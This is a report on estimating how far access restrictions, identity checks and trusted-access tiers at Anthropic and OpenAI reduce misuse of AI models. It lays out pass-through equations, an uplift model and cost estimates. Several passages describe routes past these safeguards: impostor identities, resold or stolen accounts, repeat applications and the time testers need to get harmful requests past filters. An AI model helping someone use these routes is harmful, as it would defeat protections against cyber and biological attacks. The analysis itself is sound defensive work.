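# Estimating how much access restrictions and identity checks reduce the misuse of AI models

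## What access restrictions are and which are in force

An access restriction on an AI model is any rule or technical limit on who may use the model, which of its capabilities they may use, or how much. Developers restrict access because many capabilities can be used for harm as well as good. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. Companies have restricted access most in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to offer the model to the public, and gave it to organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and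 the GPT models, runs a comparable programme, and both companies now also restrict some biology capabilities.

The benefit of such a restriction, its protective value, is the expected harm under a stated alternative release minus the expected harm under the restriction. If open release of a model would lead to ten serious attacks a year and restricted release to seven, the protective value is three attacks a year. Nobody observes both numbers, so protective value has to be estimated. The estimate depends on details that a label like "verified users only" leaves out, such as whether verification requires a passport, an entry in a company register or only a sentence typed into a form.

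### How people reach a model

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Whoever has a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers that they or their partners control.

Most people reach those servers by typing requests into an app. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. An API key, a long secret string, identifies the paying customer, and anyone who has it can send requests in that customer's name. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models as well. Other firms build products on top of a model, and their customers may never deal with the model's developer.

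For an estimate, these routes differ mainly in what the developer can see. In its own app, the developer sees the account, the payment and the conversation. When people use the model through another firm, the developer may see only that firm. Once it has published the weights, it cannot see how people use them or take back downloaded copies.

### The restrictions themselves

An identity check compares a person or firm with documents, a live photograph or registers before the provider grants access. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC), or "know your business" when the customer is a company. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the identity verification firm Persona to run the checks.

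Trusted access is a programme that gives approved users capabilities, or looser filters, that the public does not get. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Fable is the public version. Its classifiers, automated filters that screen requests, block high-risk security tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology). Organisations apply for access to Mythos, which has looser filters. The restriction therefore lies almost wholly in the filters, and a user whose request Fable blocks still gets whatever help the older model gives.

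Under API-only release, users send requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud partner's servers and never receive its weights. The term also covers access through apps. The other restrictions depend on API-only release because a company can check identities, adjust filters or count requests only while the requests pass through servers that it or its partner controls.

A usage cap limits how much one account may use a model in a given time. Users can pay to exceed some caps. For example, subscribers to Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans may use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined, and can then buy credits to continue. A cap of this kind makes misuse more expensive but does not stop a misuser who can pay.

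### Three ways a restriction can reduce harm

The most obvious effect of access restrictions is exclusion, where some would-be misusers fail the check or never qualify to apply, and so go without the model. The pass-through rate is the share of would-be misusers who still get usable access. It has to be estimated separately for each actor type, because a photo-ID check that turns away most opportunists may barely slow an intelligence service. An actor type is a class of would-be misusers with similar skill, money and persistence, such as opportunists, organised criminals or state-backed groups.

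Restrictions also add expense and delay. An individual who wants OpenAI's looser security filters needs a paid plan and a physical security key before starting the identity check. A small security firm that applies for Anthropic's middle tier without an outside accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year. These requirements can reduce harm even from people who could eventually get in, because some give up and others start later, when defenders have had more time to repair the flaws.

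The remaining effect is traceability: a company that knows who is behind an account can ban the person as well as the account, and can give the name to the police. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which scientists or state-backed groups sought help with potentially dangerous biology. In one, from May 2026, a user with ties to a military research institute asked for a draft grant application for altering the chikungunya virus to spread more easily, and Anthropic's filters flagged the request. Anthropic banned offending accounts, limited some suspicious ones to older and weaker models, and shared its findings with government authorities. It did not name the scientists publicly, for fear of harming legitimate research. The five cases show that tracing sometimes works, but not how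 often, because nobody knows how many similar users Anthropic missed.

These effects are not independent, so an estimate that multiplies them as if they were will be too high. Someone who passes a check under a borrowed name defeats both exclusion and traceability, because the trail leads to the name's owner. Someone who passes under their own name, with a real job at a real firm, gets past exclusion but is still easy to find.

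### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic expanded this initial group of roughly 50 by about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on less powerful models for vetted security professionals. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers. It uses tiers because the filters on its public models "block most cyber work", including legitimate work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

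The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations on any paid plan may apply. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work and accept the terms. The page lists no required proof that the description is true, but Anthropic encourages evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

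Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses, and the writing of exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. Only organisations may apply, and the proofs are much heavier:

- An in-house team shows evidence of its organisation's security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid scheme for rewarding bug reports that has run for at least 12 months. It names the team, its lead and its approximate headcount, confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supplies professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
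- A testing firm needs one recognised proof in its own name, for instance an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.
- A smaller firm without such a proof needs the year-old registration, public information about its testing services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted work document or client reference from the last 12 months.

Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but demand has made them take longer. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer networks. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and say which of their work the middle tier prevents. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing members moved into this tier in October. They needed no new approval for models they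 already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

The number of people one approval covers depends on the tier. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users, and Specialized Access, the top tier, allows up to 25. Administrators count towards these limits, and if an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations moved to Specialized Access and filled 25 seats each, about 5,000 people would have it. Defense Access has no default limit, and on a Team plan it extends to every user in the organisation, so the number of people who have it cannot be worked out from the number of approvals. The applicant verifies their identity, but the published rules don't require documents from colleagues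 who share the access.

Anthropic tested what each access tier unlocks by running its Opus 5.5 model on a benchmark of multistage attacks, with the filters set as they are for each kind of user. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. For this kind of attack, an impostor who obtains only Defense Access therefore gains much less than one who obtains Red Team Access, with 8% of attempts succeeding compared with 68%. The 8% is a rough figure, because the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 19% even if the 50 attempts were independent, and repeated attempts at the same challenge are not. The test also covered only whole operations that the model carried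 out by itself, so it is a weak guide to how much the looser filters would help a skilled person who wanted help with a single step.

Anthropic also has rules for credentials, the keys and logins that approved users use to prove who they are. Organisations with Defense Access attest, which is only a promise, that they use multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password) and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake website cannot capture, and long-lived keys will be banned. The higher tiers already require that stronger login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one centrally managed login for all company systems) and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic enforces some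 of these rules technically. Its console leaves a Defense workspace inactive if the API keys last longer than seven days, and for the higher tiers it requires customers to turn API keys off. The page describes no comparable test of the background checks.

Participants must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the programme for internal work without data retention. Only these organisations can currently use the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Use is harder to trace on Bedrock than elsewhere in the programme. A planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would monitor for misuse using data held in the customer's own cloud storage.

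Some activities are forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last ban does not catch careful criminals, who do not state their intent. The programme does not change Anthropic's filters on biology.

Approval covers an organisation's own security work. An organisation needs separate approval to serve clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, so the chance of eventually being approved is higher than the chance of passing one review. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without belonging to any tier of the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

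### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme started as Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gave its premise as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" and listed large banks, security vendors and Cisco among the first participants. In May, the company launched Daybreak, which is now the name of its cybersecurity suite. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the present tiers, Blue and Red, to 10 August.

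What each tier allows depends on the model as well as the task. Under its rules from the end of November, OpenAI gives Blue users "reduced refusals" on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models, Blue users normally face the same safeguards as the public. Red users get looser filters on all of these models and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. Blue users in an organisation that holds Red approval also get the looser filters on the GPT-6.1 models and GPT-6 Astra. With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue.

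The two companies restrict access differently. Anthropic lets approved individuals use its strongest security model, Mythos 5.2, but with filters that still stop most offensive work. OpenAI loosens filters for individuals on models a step behind its newest, but not on the newest themselves. An impostor who passes an identity check as an individual therefore gains something different from each company, and a single figure for "misuse by people who fake an identity check" would hide that difference.

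OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before the identity check, they must switch on Advanced Account Security, which disables password sign-in and requires at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard for phishing-resistant login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* mentions a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as device health as parts of the identity check. The article distinguishes identity proofing, which ties a real person to the account once, from the hardware key, which protects the account at every later login because an attacker who steals the password still lacks the key. The key doesn't stop an approved user from willingly lending or selling access.

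OpenAI first announced the hardware requirement for 1 September 2026, and its help pages later gave existing users until 1 October to comply. A user who disables the extra security or no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. Support staff cannot override a refusal. The checks have also failed at least once. OpenAI acknowledges a technical issue in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again, but it does not say how many accounts were affected. An estimate of the pass-through rate should allow for such faults as well as for impostors who beat a working check.

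Organisations follow a different process from individuals. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation fills in an intake form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own decision about whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Red approval is separate and requires the organisation to enforce single sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. After approval, every control is off until an administrator turns it on for chosen staff or projects. The hardware-key rule for individuals does not apply to this process.

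OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak or using it for outside customers. Customers can seek "zero data retention" separately from Daybreak approval, whereas Anthropic makes retention a condition of entry and grants exceptions. For GPT-6 Cyber, a project without retention generally also needs a system that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. On paper, Anthropic's default therefore leaves investigators more records.

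### Ordinary accounts and biology

Anthropic also checks the identity of some users who have not applied for anything. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* dates the first of these checks to April 2026, and a privacy policy in force since 8 July covers them for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Users may be asked to verify when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of what Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* calls routine platform integrity checks. They must show Persona an original photo ID, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Those who fail get several more attempts. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can access them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

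Anthropic's identity check establishes who a user is but does not ask about their work or purpose. Its effect also depends on how many would-be misusers are asked to complete it. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what share of users are asked. If the check reaches one misuser in ten and stops half of those, 95% of misusers still get through. OpenAI also occasionally asks some ordinary users for government ID, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

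Restrictions in biology are newer. In August 2026, Anthropic confirmed in *Expanding support for scientists* that Fable models would go on blocking professional biology and drug-development queries. It also said that it was building an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had already enrolled the first participants. Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also has a limited programme, described in *Life science research special access program*, and says it will consider applicants' biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

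### What the companies check

The table groups the checks into documents, employers, stated purposes and credentials. The last column is inferred from the published rules. Either company may check more than it discloses, so a blank in that column is worth asking about but does not prove a gap.

| Programme | What the company checks | What the published rules leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: selective check on ordinary accounts | Document: photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Employer, purpose, who uses the account afterwards |
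| Anthropic: Defense Access | Document: applicant's photo ID. Employer: registration details, for organisations. Purpose: a description. Credential: multi-factor login, short-lived keys | Whether the description is true; the identity of colleagues who share the access |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | As for Defense, plus a professional record, stronger login and attested background checks | Whether the owner of each target gave permission |
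| Anthropic: Specialized Access | As for Red Team, plus authority to test critical systems and a review with the US government | What approved staff do later, except through monitoring |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, individuals | Document: government ID. Purpose: described if asked. Credential: physical security key | Whether the described work is real |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, organisations | Employer: business verification and a suitability review. Purpose: planned workflows | The identity of each employee who gets access |
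| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | As for Blue organisations, plus separate approval and single sign-on | Whether the owner of each target gave permission |
| Both: life-science programmes | Employer and research purpose; at OpenAI also biosafety and security controls | What happens in the laboratory after the answer |

The columns on the left are fullest where a check is easy and a third party keeps the record, such as for passports, company registers, certificates and login hardware. Misusers lie about their purpose, and below the top tiers the companies mostly accept the purpose an applicant states, then rely on filters and monitoring to detect false claims.

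These rules also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's credential rules for Defense Access change on 15 December 2026, and OpenAI will remove its older GPT-5.5-Cyber model from the API on 1 February 2027. An estimate of how much protection the restrictions provide should therefore state the date, access tier and model.

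## Choosing the comparison and setting up the calculation

The protective value of a restriction is the difference between the expected harm with it and the expected harm under the release that would have happened instead, so estimating it requires specifying that alternative. Four alternatives cover most cases: the developer could publish the weights, sell API access to anyone with no filters on dangerous requests, offer the model to everyone behind filters (as Anthropic does with Fable), or keep the model for its own staff.

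Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated how much a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would add to the annual harm from cybercrime under several kinds of release. Their estimate for trusted access was $0.32 billion. Subtracting that from their estimates for the four alternatives gives four protective values for the same programme.

| Alternative release | Added harm under the alternative, per year | Protective value of trusted access, per year |
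|---|---|---|
| Open release of weights | $135.8 billion | $135.5 billion |
| API open to anyone | $67.9 billion | $67.6 billion |
| General release behind filters | $39.3 billion | $39.0 billion |
| No release | under $0.01 billion | about −$0.3 billion |

The dollar amounts are the researchers' own guesses, but the change of sign doesn't depend on them. A programme that admits some outsiders lets in fewer misusers than an API open to anyone, and more than a model that no outsider can use.

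Whether Anthropic's current arrangement looks good or bad depends on the alternative. If the alternative is to give everyone Mythos 5.2 with its looser filters, the Cyber Verification Program keeps out most would-be misusers, but it adds some risk compared with selling only Fable, because a few approved users will lend, lose or abuse their access.

The most informative comparison is usually with what the developer would otherwise have done. Comparing Project Glasswing with an open API, for example, credits the programme with preventing a release of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had not planned. If the developer's second choice is unknown, giving estimates against two alternatives is better than picking the one that makes the restrictions look more effective.

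The comparison with no release also depends on what approved users do with the model. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, so defenders would need to prevent only about 0.06% of it to cancel the $0.32 billion. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the large US technology firms in Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but this was because the firms disclosed more flaws, and the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that the programme did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it has already reduced attacks.

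### What the misuser could use instead

The calculation contains a second comparison, which is easy to confuse with the choice of alternative release. The added chance of success depends on what the misuser could do with the best substitute available to them. Companies use very different baselines for this comparison. In the safety policies that Anterola and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind measures added cyber harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI names no comparison for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the common term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds over a baseline, and lists the lack of a shared baseline among the field's unsolved problems.

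The choice of comparison greatly affects the estimate. Suppose a misuser has a 2% chance of success with 2021 tools, 9% with the best rival model and 10% with the new model. The new model adds eight percentage points compared with 2021 tools, but only one compared with the rival. Restricting it can lower the misuser's chance of success by only one point, because a misuser who is shut out will turn to the rival. The one-point difference is therefore the right one for estimating protective value, and it will change as rivals release new models.

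A company can also mislead by reporting only the smaller number. If each new model adds one point of risk to the last, ten releases add ten points, though no single release looks dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this and notes that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly but cannot recall published weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. An analyst can avoid this problem by estimating the restriction's value against the best current substitute and tracking total risk against a fixed baseline, such as 2021 tools.

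Analysts often get two details wrong here. If the alternative is publishing the weights, the published copy does not count as a substitute for the restricted model, because it would not exist under the restriction. When Fable blocks a request and an older model answers, the older model's help belongs in the baseline, since anyone can get it. The comparison also requires testing models against existing tools and proprietary models, which most evaluations still do not do systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

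### The equation

The harm that a model adds in a year is a sum over actor types:

$$H = \sum_i N_i \times q_i \times u_i \times D_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people of type $i$ who try to misuse the model in a year, $q_i$ is their pass-through rate, $u_i$ is the added chance of success for someone who gets in, and $D_i$ is the average harm from one success. Suppose 200 people of one type try in a year, 30% get usable access, access raises the chance of success by five percentage points for those who get it, and a success costs its victims $2 million on average. This type then adds 200 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $6 million, in expected harm a year.

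In these terms, the protective value is:

$$V = H_{\text{alternative}} - H_{\text{restricted}}$$

Misusers who would succeed without the model do the same harm under either release, so that harm cancels in the subtraction and nobody needs to estimate it.

The subtraction works only if $N_i$ is the same on both sides. Someone who would have tried but gives up when asked for a passport belongs in $N_i$ and counts as not getting through. An analyst who counts only those who submit a passport will find a higher pass-through rate and underestimate how much the check reduces misuse.

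Counting people also becomes awkward when a model can carry out attacks by itself. Anterola and colleagues point out that the number of attacks may then depend more on what the model can do than on how many people want to attack. In that case $N_i$ should count attempts, and a usage cap can lower it.

Dividing the protective value by the harm under the alternative gives the share of model-added risk that the restriction removes. The formula is simplest when everyone gets in under the alternative and the restriction changes nothing except the pass-through rates:

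$$S = \sum_i w_i (1 - q_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{N_i u_i D_i}{\sum_k N_k u_k D_k}$$

The term $1 - q_i$ is the fraction of a type that the restriction keeps out. The weight $w_i$ is that type's share of the harm the model would add if everyone had access. Headcount is only one of the three factors in the weight, so a small group can dominate the result.

Suppose that 990 opportunists would each add $1,000 of expected harm and ten skilled criminals would each add $1 million. An identity check stops 99% of the opportunists and 20% of the skilled criminals, which is 982 of the 1,000 people, or 98%. But the opportunists account for about $1 million of the expected harm and the skilled criminals for $10 million, so the check removes only 27% of the total. If a company reports the 98% figure, readers learn what share of applicants it stopped but very little about how much harm it prevented.

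*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows a similar imbalance. It estimates the risk that a lone individual or tiny group starts an epidemic, and its model covers about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others. Multiplying Righetti's central values for a world without AI help shows that the biologists make about 36% of the attempts that nobody would stop, though they are less than 0.1% of the people. The 200 million others are 91% of the people but make only about 16% of those attempts, so a restriction that turned them all away would leave most of the danger in place.

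The percentage of risk that safeguards remove also depends on whether it is measured against the risk AI adds or the total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The forecast rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. In these forecasts, the measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, which is 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total risk.

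The experts' 89% estimate is for a bundle of measures that included closed weights, safeguards against people tricking the model, and a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. It therefore doesn't show the effect of access restrictions alone, since the screening duty would help whatever a developer did about access.

### Several ways in

A pass-through rate has to cover every route a misuser might take. Suppose that, within one actor type, 20% could pass the identity check as impostors, 30% could buy resold access and 10% could get a stolen account. If success by one route is unrelated to success by another, the chance of failing at all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 50.4%, so 49.6% gain access.

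Anterola and colleagues use this formula for any step of an attack that can succeed in more than one way, and note that the result is never lower than the rate for the best single route. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gets the same result by giving each route a constant yearly rate and adding the rates. Yearly rates of 0.223, 0.357 and 0.105 correspond to chances of 20%, 30% and 10% within a year. Their sum, 0.685, again corresponds to 49.6%. Adding rates therefore assumes independence, just as multiplying the chances of failure does. As Commey says, it rules out common shocks, such as a crackdown that closes several routes in the same week.

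If the routes are not independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 30% if everyone who could use a false identity or a stolen account could also buy resold access, and 60%, the sum of the shares for each route, if nobody could use more than one route.

For skilled actors, the lower half of that range is more plausible, provided the three rates are right. Money, patience and contacts help with every route, so people who could use one route could often use another. Suppose half of the type has these advantages and succeeds at rates of 40%, 60% and 20%, while the other half always fails. The averages are still 20%, 30% and 10%, but the share who get in by at least one route falls from 49.6% to 40.4%. Specialisation raises that share, because a group that has put all its effort into resold accounts may never have learned to do anything else. If many groups are like that,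 the figure moves towards 60%.

For the best-resourced groups, the success rate of each route matters more than the overlap between routes, because these groups can keep trying. Anthropic accepts repeat applications, so a 20% chance of approval becomes 59% over four attempts if each review is independent, though it would be lower if reviewers remembered a bad application. If one route works 90% of the time and the others 50% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is between 90% and 100%, so the assumed overlap makes little difference.

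A reasonable procedure is to split a type into stronger and weaker groups where evidence supports this, assume independence within each group, and report the bounds beside the result.

A skill that helps with everything lowers the estimated share of people who succeed when they have alternative routes, but raises it when they have to pass several barriers in a row. Suppose 20% of a type could get an account and 30% could defeat the filters. Multiplying gives 6% who could do both, but if everyone who can get an account can also defeat the filters, the figure is 20%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the same problem for AI safety techniques in general, where several imperfect protections are worth much less if they fail together.

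### The uplift model

The equation treats access as something people have or lack, but many misusers could get past a set of safeguards if they spent enough time trying. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a model based on how long this takes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

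The method starts with a test of the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a path to the harm, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to what an unprotected model would have provided. The company records how long each tester took to get one request fulfilled, then two, and so on. This gives a curve for each tester, and the company combines the curves into one.

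Experts next estimate the risk without the assistant. They need the number of attempts per year ($a$), the damage from a success ($D$), how long people are willing to spend on an attempt (the distribution $f_T$), and the chance of success after a given time without AI ($p_{\text{none}}$). Averaging the chance of success over the time people will spend gives the expected harm:

$$R_{\text{none}} = a D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

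(The paper prints the unprotected model's success curve in this formula, but its definitions make clear that the curve without AI belongs there.)

The experts then estimate a second curve, $p_{\text{pre}}$, for people who have the assistant with no safeguards. Finally, they stretch that curve using the testers' results. If a novice makes $Q$ useful requests a day, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days of evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

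$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Putting this delayed curve into the first formula gives the risk with safeguards, $R_{\text{post}}$. The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. Safeguards reduce harm in this model because some people give up before they succeed.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers from an unprotected assistant and can use two a day, so reaching a 10% chance of success takes 30 days. Without AI, it takes 200 days. Of all attempts, 40% last at least 30 days, 10% last at least 75 and 2% last at least 200. The chance of success per attempt is then 4% with the unprotected assistant and 0.2% without AI. If testers needed 45 extra days to get the 60 answers past the safeguards, a novice needs 75 days, and the chance falls to 1%. The safeguards cut the uplift from 3.8 percentage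 points to 0.8, a 79% reduction. With 50 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the added harm falls from $19 million to $4 million a year.

Account bans and identity checks enter this model as extra time. In the main test, the company tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, because testers who were actually banned would spend their days replacing accounts. A separate group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the testers cannot use. The company needs to repeat this second test only when it changes its identity checks. If the testers in the example would have been banned three times, and each new account took five days, the novice would need 90 days. If 7% of attempts last that long, the uplift drops from 0.8 points to 0.5.

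This treatment suits a check that delays people. It also covers a misuser who can never get an account, whose delay is infinite. But if an analyst has already counted the delay from identity checks, multiplying the result by a pass-through rate for the same checks would count one barrier twice.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a company can choose its numbers cautiously to compensate. Two of the assumptions matter most for access restrictions. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, which makes the risk look too small because their model leaves out people who would try only because the assistant exists. The second is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This makes identity checks look too weak because the formula leaves out the fear of being identified, even though the hypothetical company reports serious cases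 to the police.

An analyst can also use the model to estimate how fast a company must react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which someone suddenly publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the company's limit, because novices still had to do the rest of the work. A company that could fix the fault or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. It would not have this margin for attacks that need only a few answers, a case the paper does not resolve. The paper also covers only novices. Organised criminals and state-backed groups have more money and patience, so an analyst would need separate curves for them.

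### Newer models with access as an input

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm expected from an API open to anyone by a factor for each other kind of release. They set these factors separately for five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled fraudsters to states. The factor for open weights is 2 in every tier, and for filtered public access it is between 0.45 and 0.60. For trusted access, it is 0.001 for the lowest tier, then 0.005, 0.009 and 0.045 for the middle tiers, and 0.090 for states.

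Each multiplier is the product of four factors, plus an allowance for leaks. The factors are the share of actors who get access, how much of the model's capability they keep, how much they can use it, and how often they escape detection. The researchers put the first factor for trusted access at 0.01 in the lowest tier and near 1 in the highest, since a state can pose as a legitimate user. The multipliers imply that the other factors together cut harm roughly tenfold in both tiers. Almost all the protection against states therefore comes from filters, caps and monitoring rather than identity checks.

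That tenfold cut brings trusted access below $1 billion a year, a figure Anterola and colleagues borrow from California's definition of a catastrophic incident and treat as a rough reference point for their totals. Their total for trusted access is $0.32 billion. If approved users kept the model's full capability and nobody detected them, and the middle tiers followed the same pattern, the total would be about $3.2 billion. The researchers say only an audit could establish whether a real programme performs as well as their multipliers suggest.

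Their model also differs from the uplift model by allowing AI to increase the number of attacks. For phishing, for instance, it adds attempts equal to 20% of the existing number. It covers skilled groups too. However, its multipliers aren't linked to any test, and a link to tests is the uplift model's strength. The two models could be combined by using testers' results to set the multipliers for the lower tiers.

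Commey assumes that skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each obtain an adequate substitute for a restricted model at some random time, through theft, intermediaries, distillation or a rival's release. The restriction's value is the harm avoided before attackers obtain a substitute, minus what defenders lose while waiting for one. Commey's rates for obtaining substitutes already include rival models, so an analyst who uses them should not subtract the effect of rival models again.

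The result is a score for overall welfare, which counts the benefits of access as well as harm. With Commey's illustrative starting values, permanently controlled access scores −1.459. That is better than publishing weights with minimal restrictions (−1.955), but worse than publishing them with default safeguards (−1.112) or giving selected defenders a head start of about 1.7 years before publication (−1.067). Here too, how a restriction rates depends on the alternative it is compared with, although a low score in this model can come from lost benefits as well as from attacks.

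### When the inputs are guesses

Multiplying guesses produces another guess, however precise it looks, and the researchers who build these models largely agree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on nine attack scenarios but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Righetti's 90% interval for a future AI that coaches attackers runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Anterola and colleagues have two estimates of how often a capable model completes a break-in from start to finish: 60% from tests on a simulated company network, and 8.4% from multiplying estimates for each step. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that a company with a numerical limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates.

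The structure is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. Anterola and colleagues' figures rely on an estimate of total cybercrime damage with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the protective value of trusted access tenfold. The share of model-added risk removed stays at about 99.5%, because the same error affects both releases and cancels out when the share is calculated. A company that only needs the share can therefore ignore the uncertainty about total damage.

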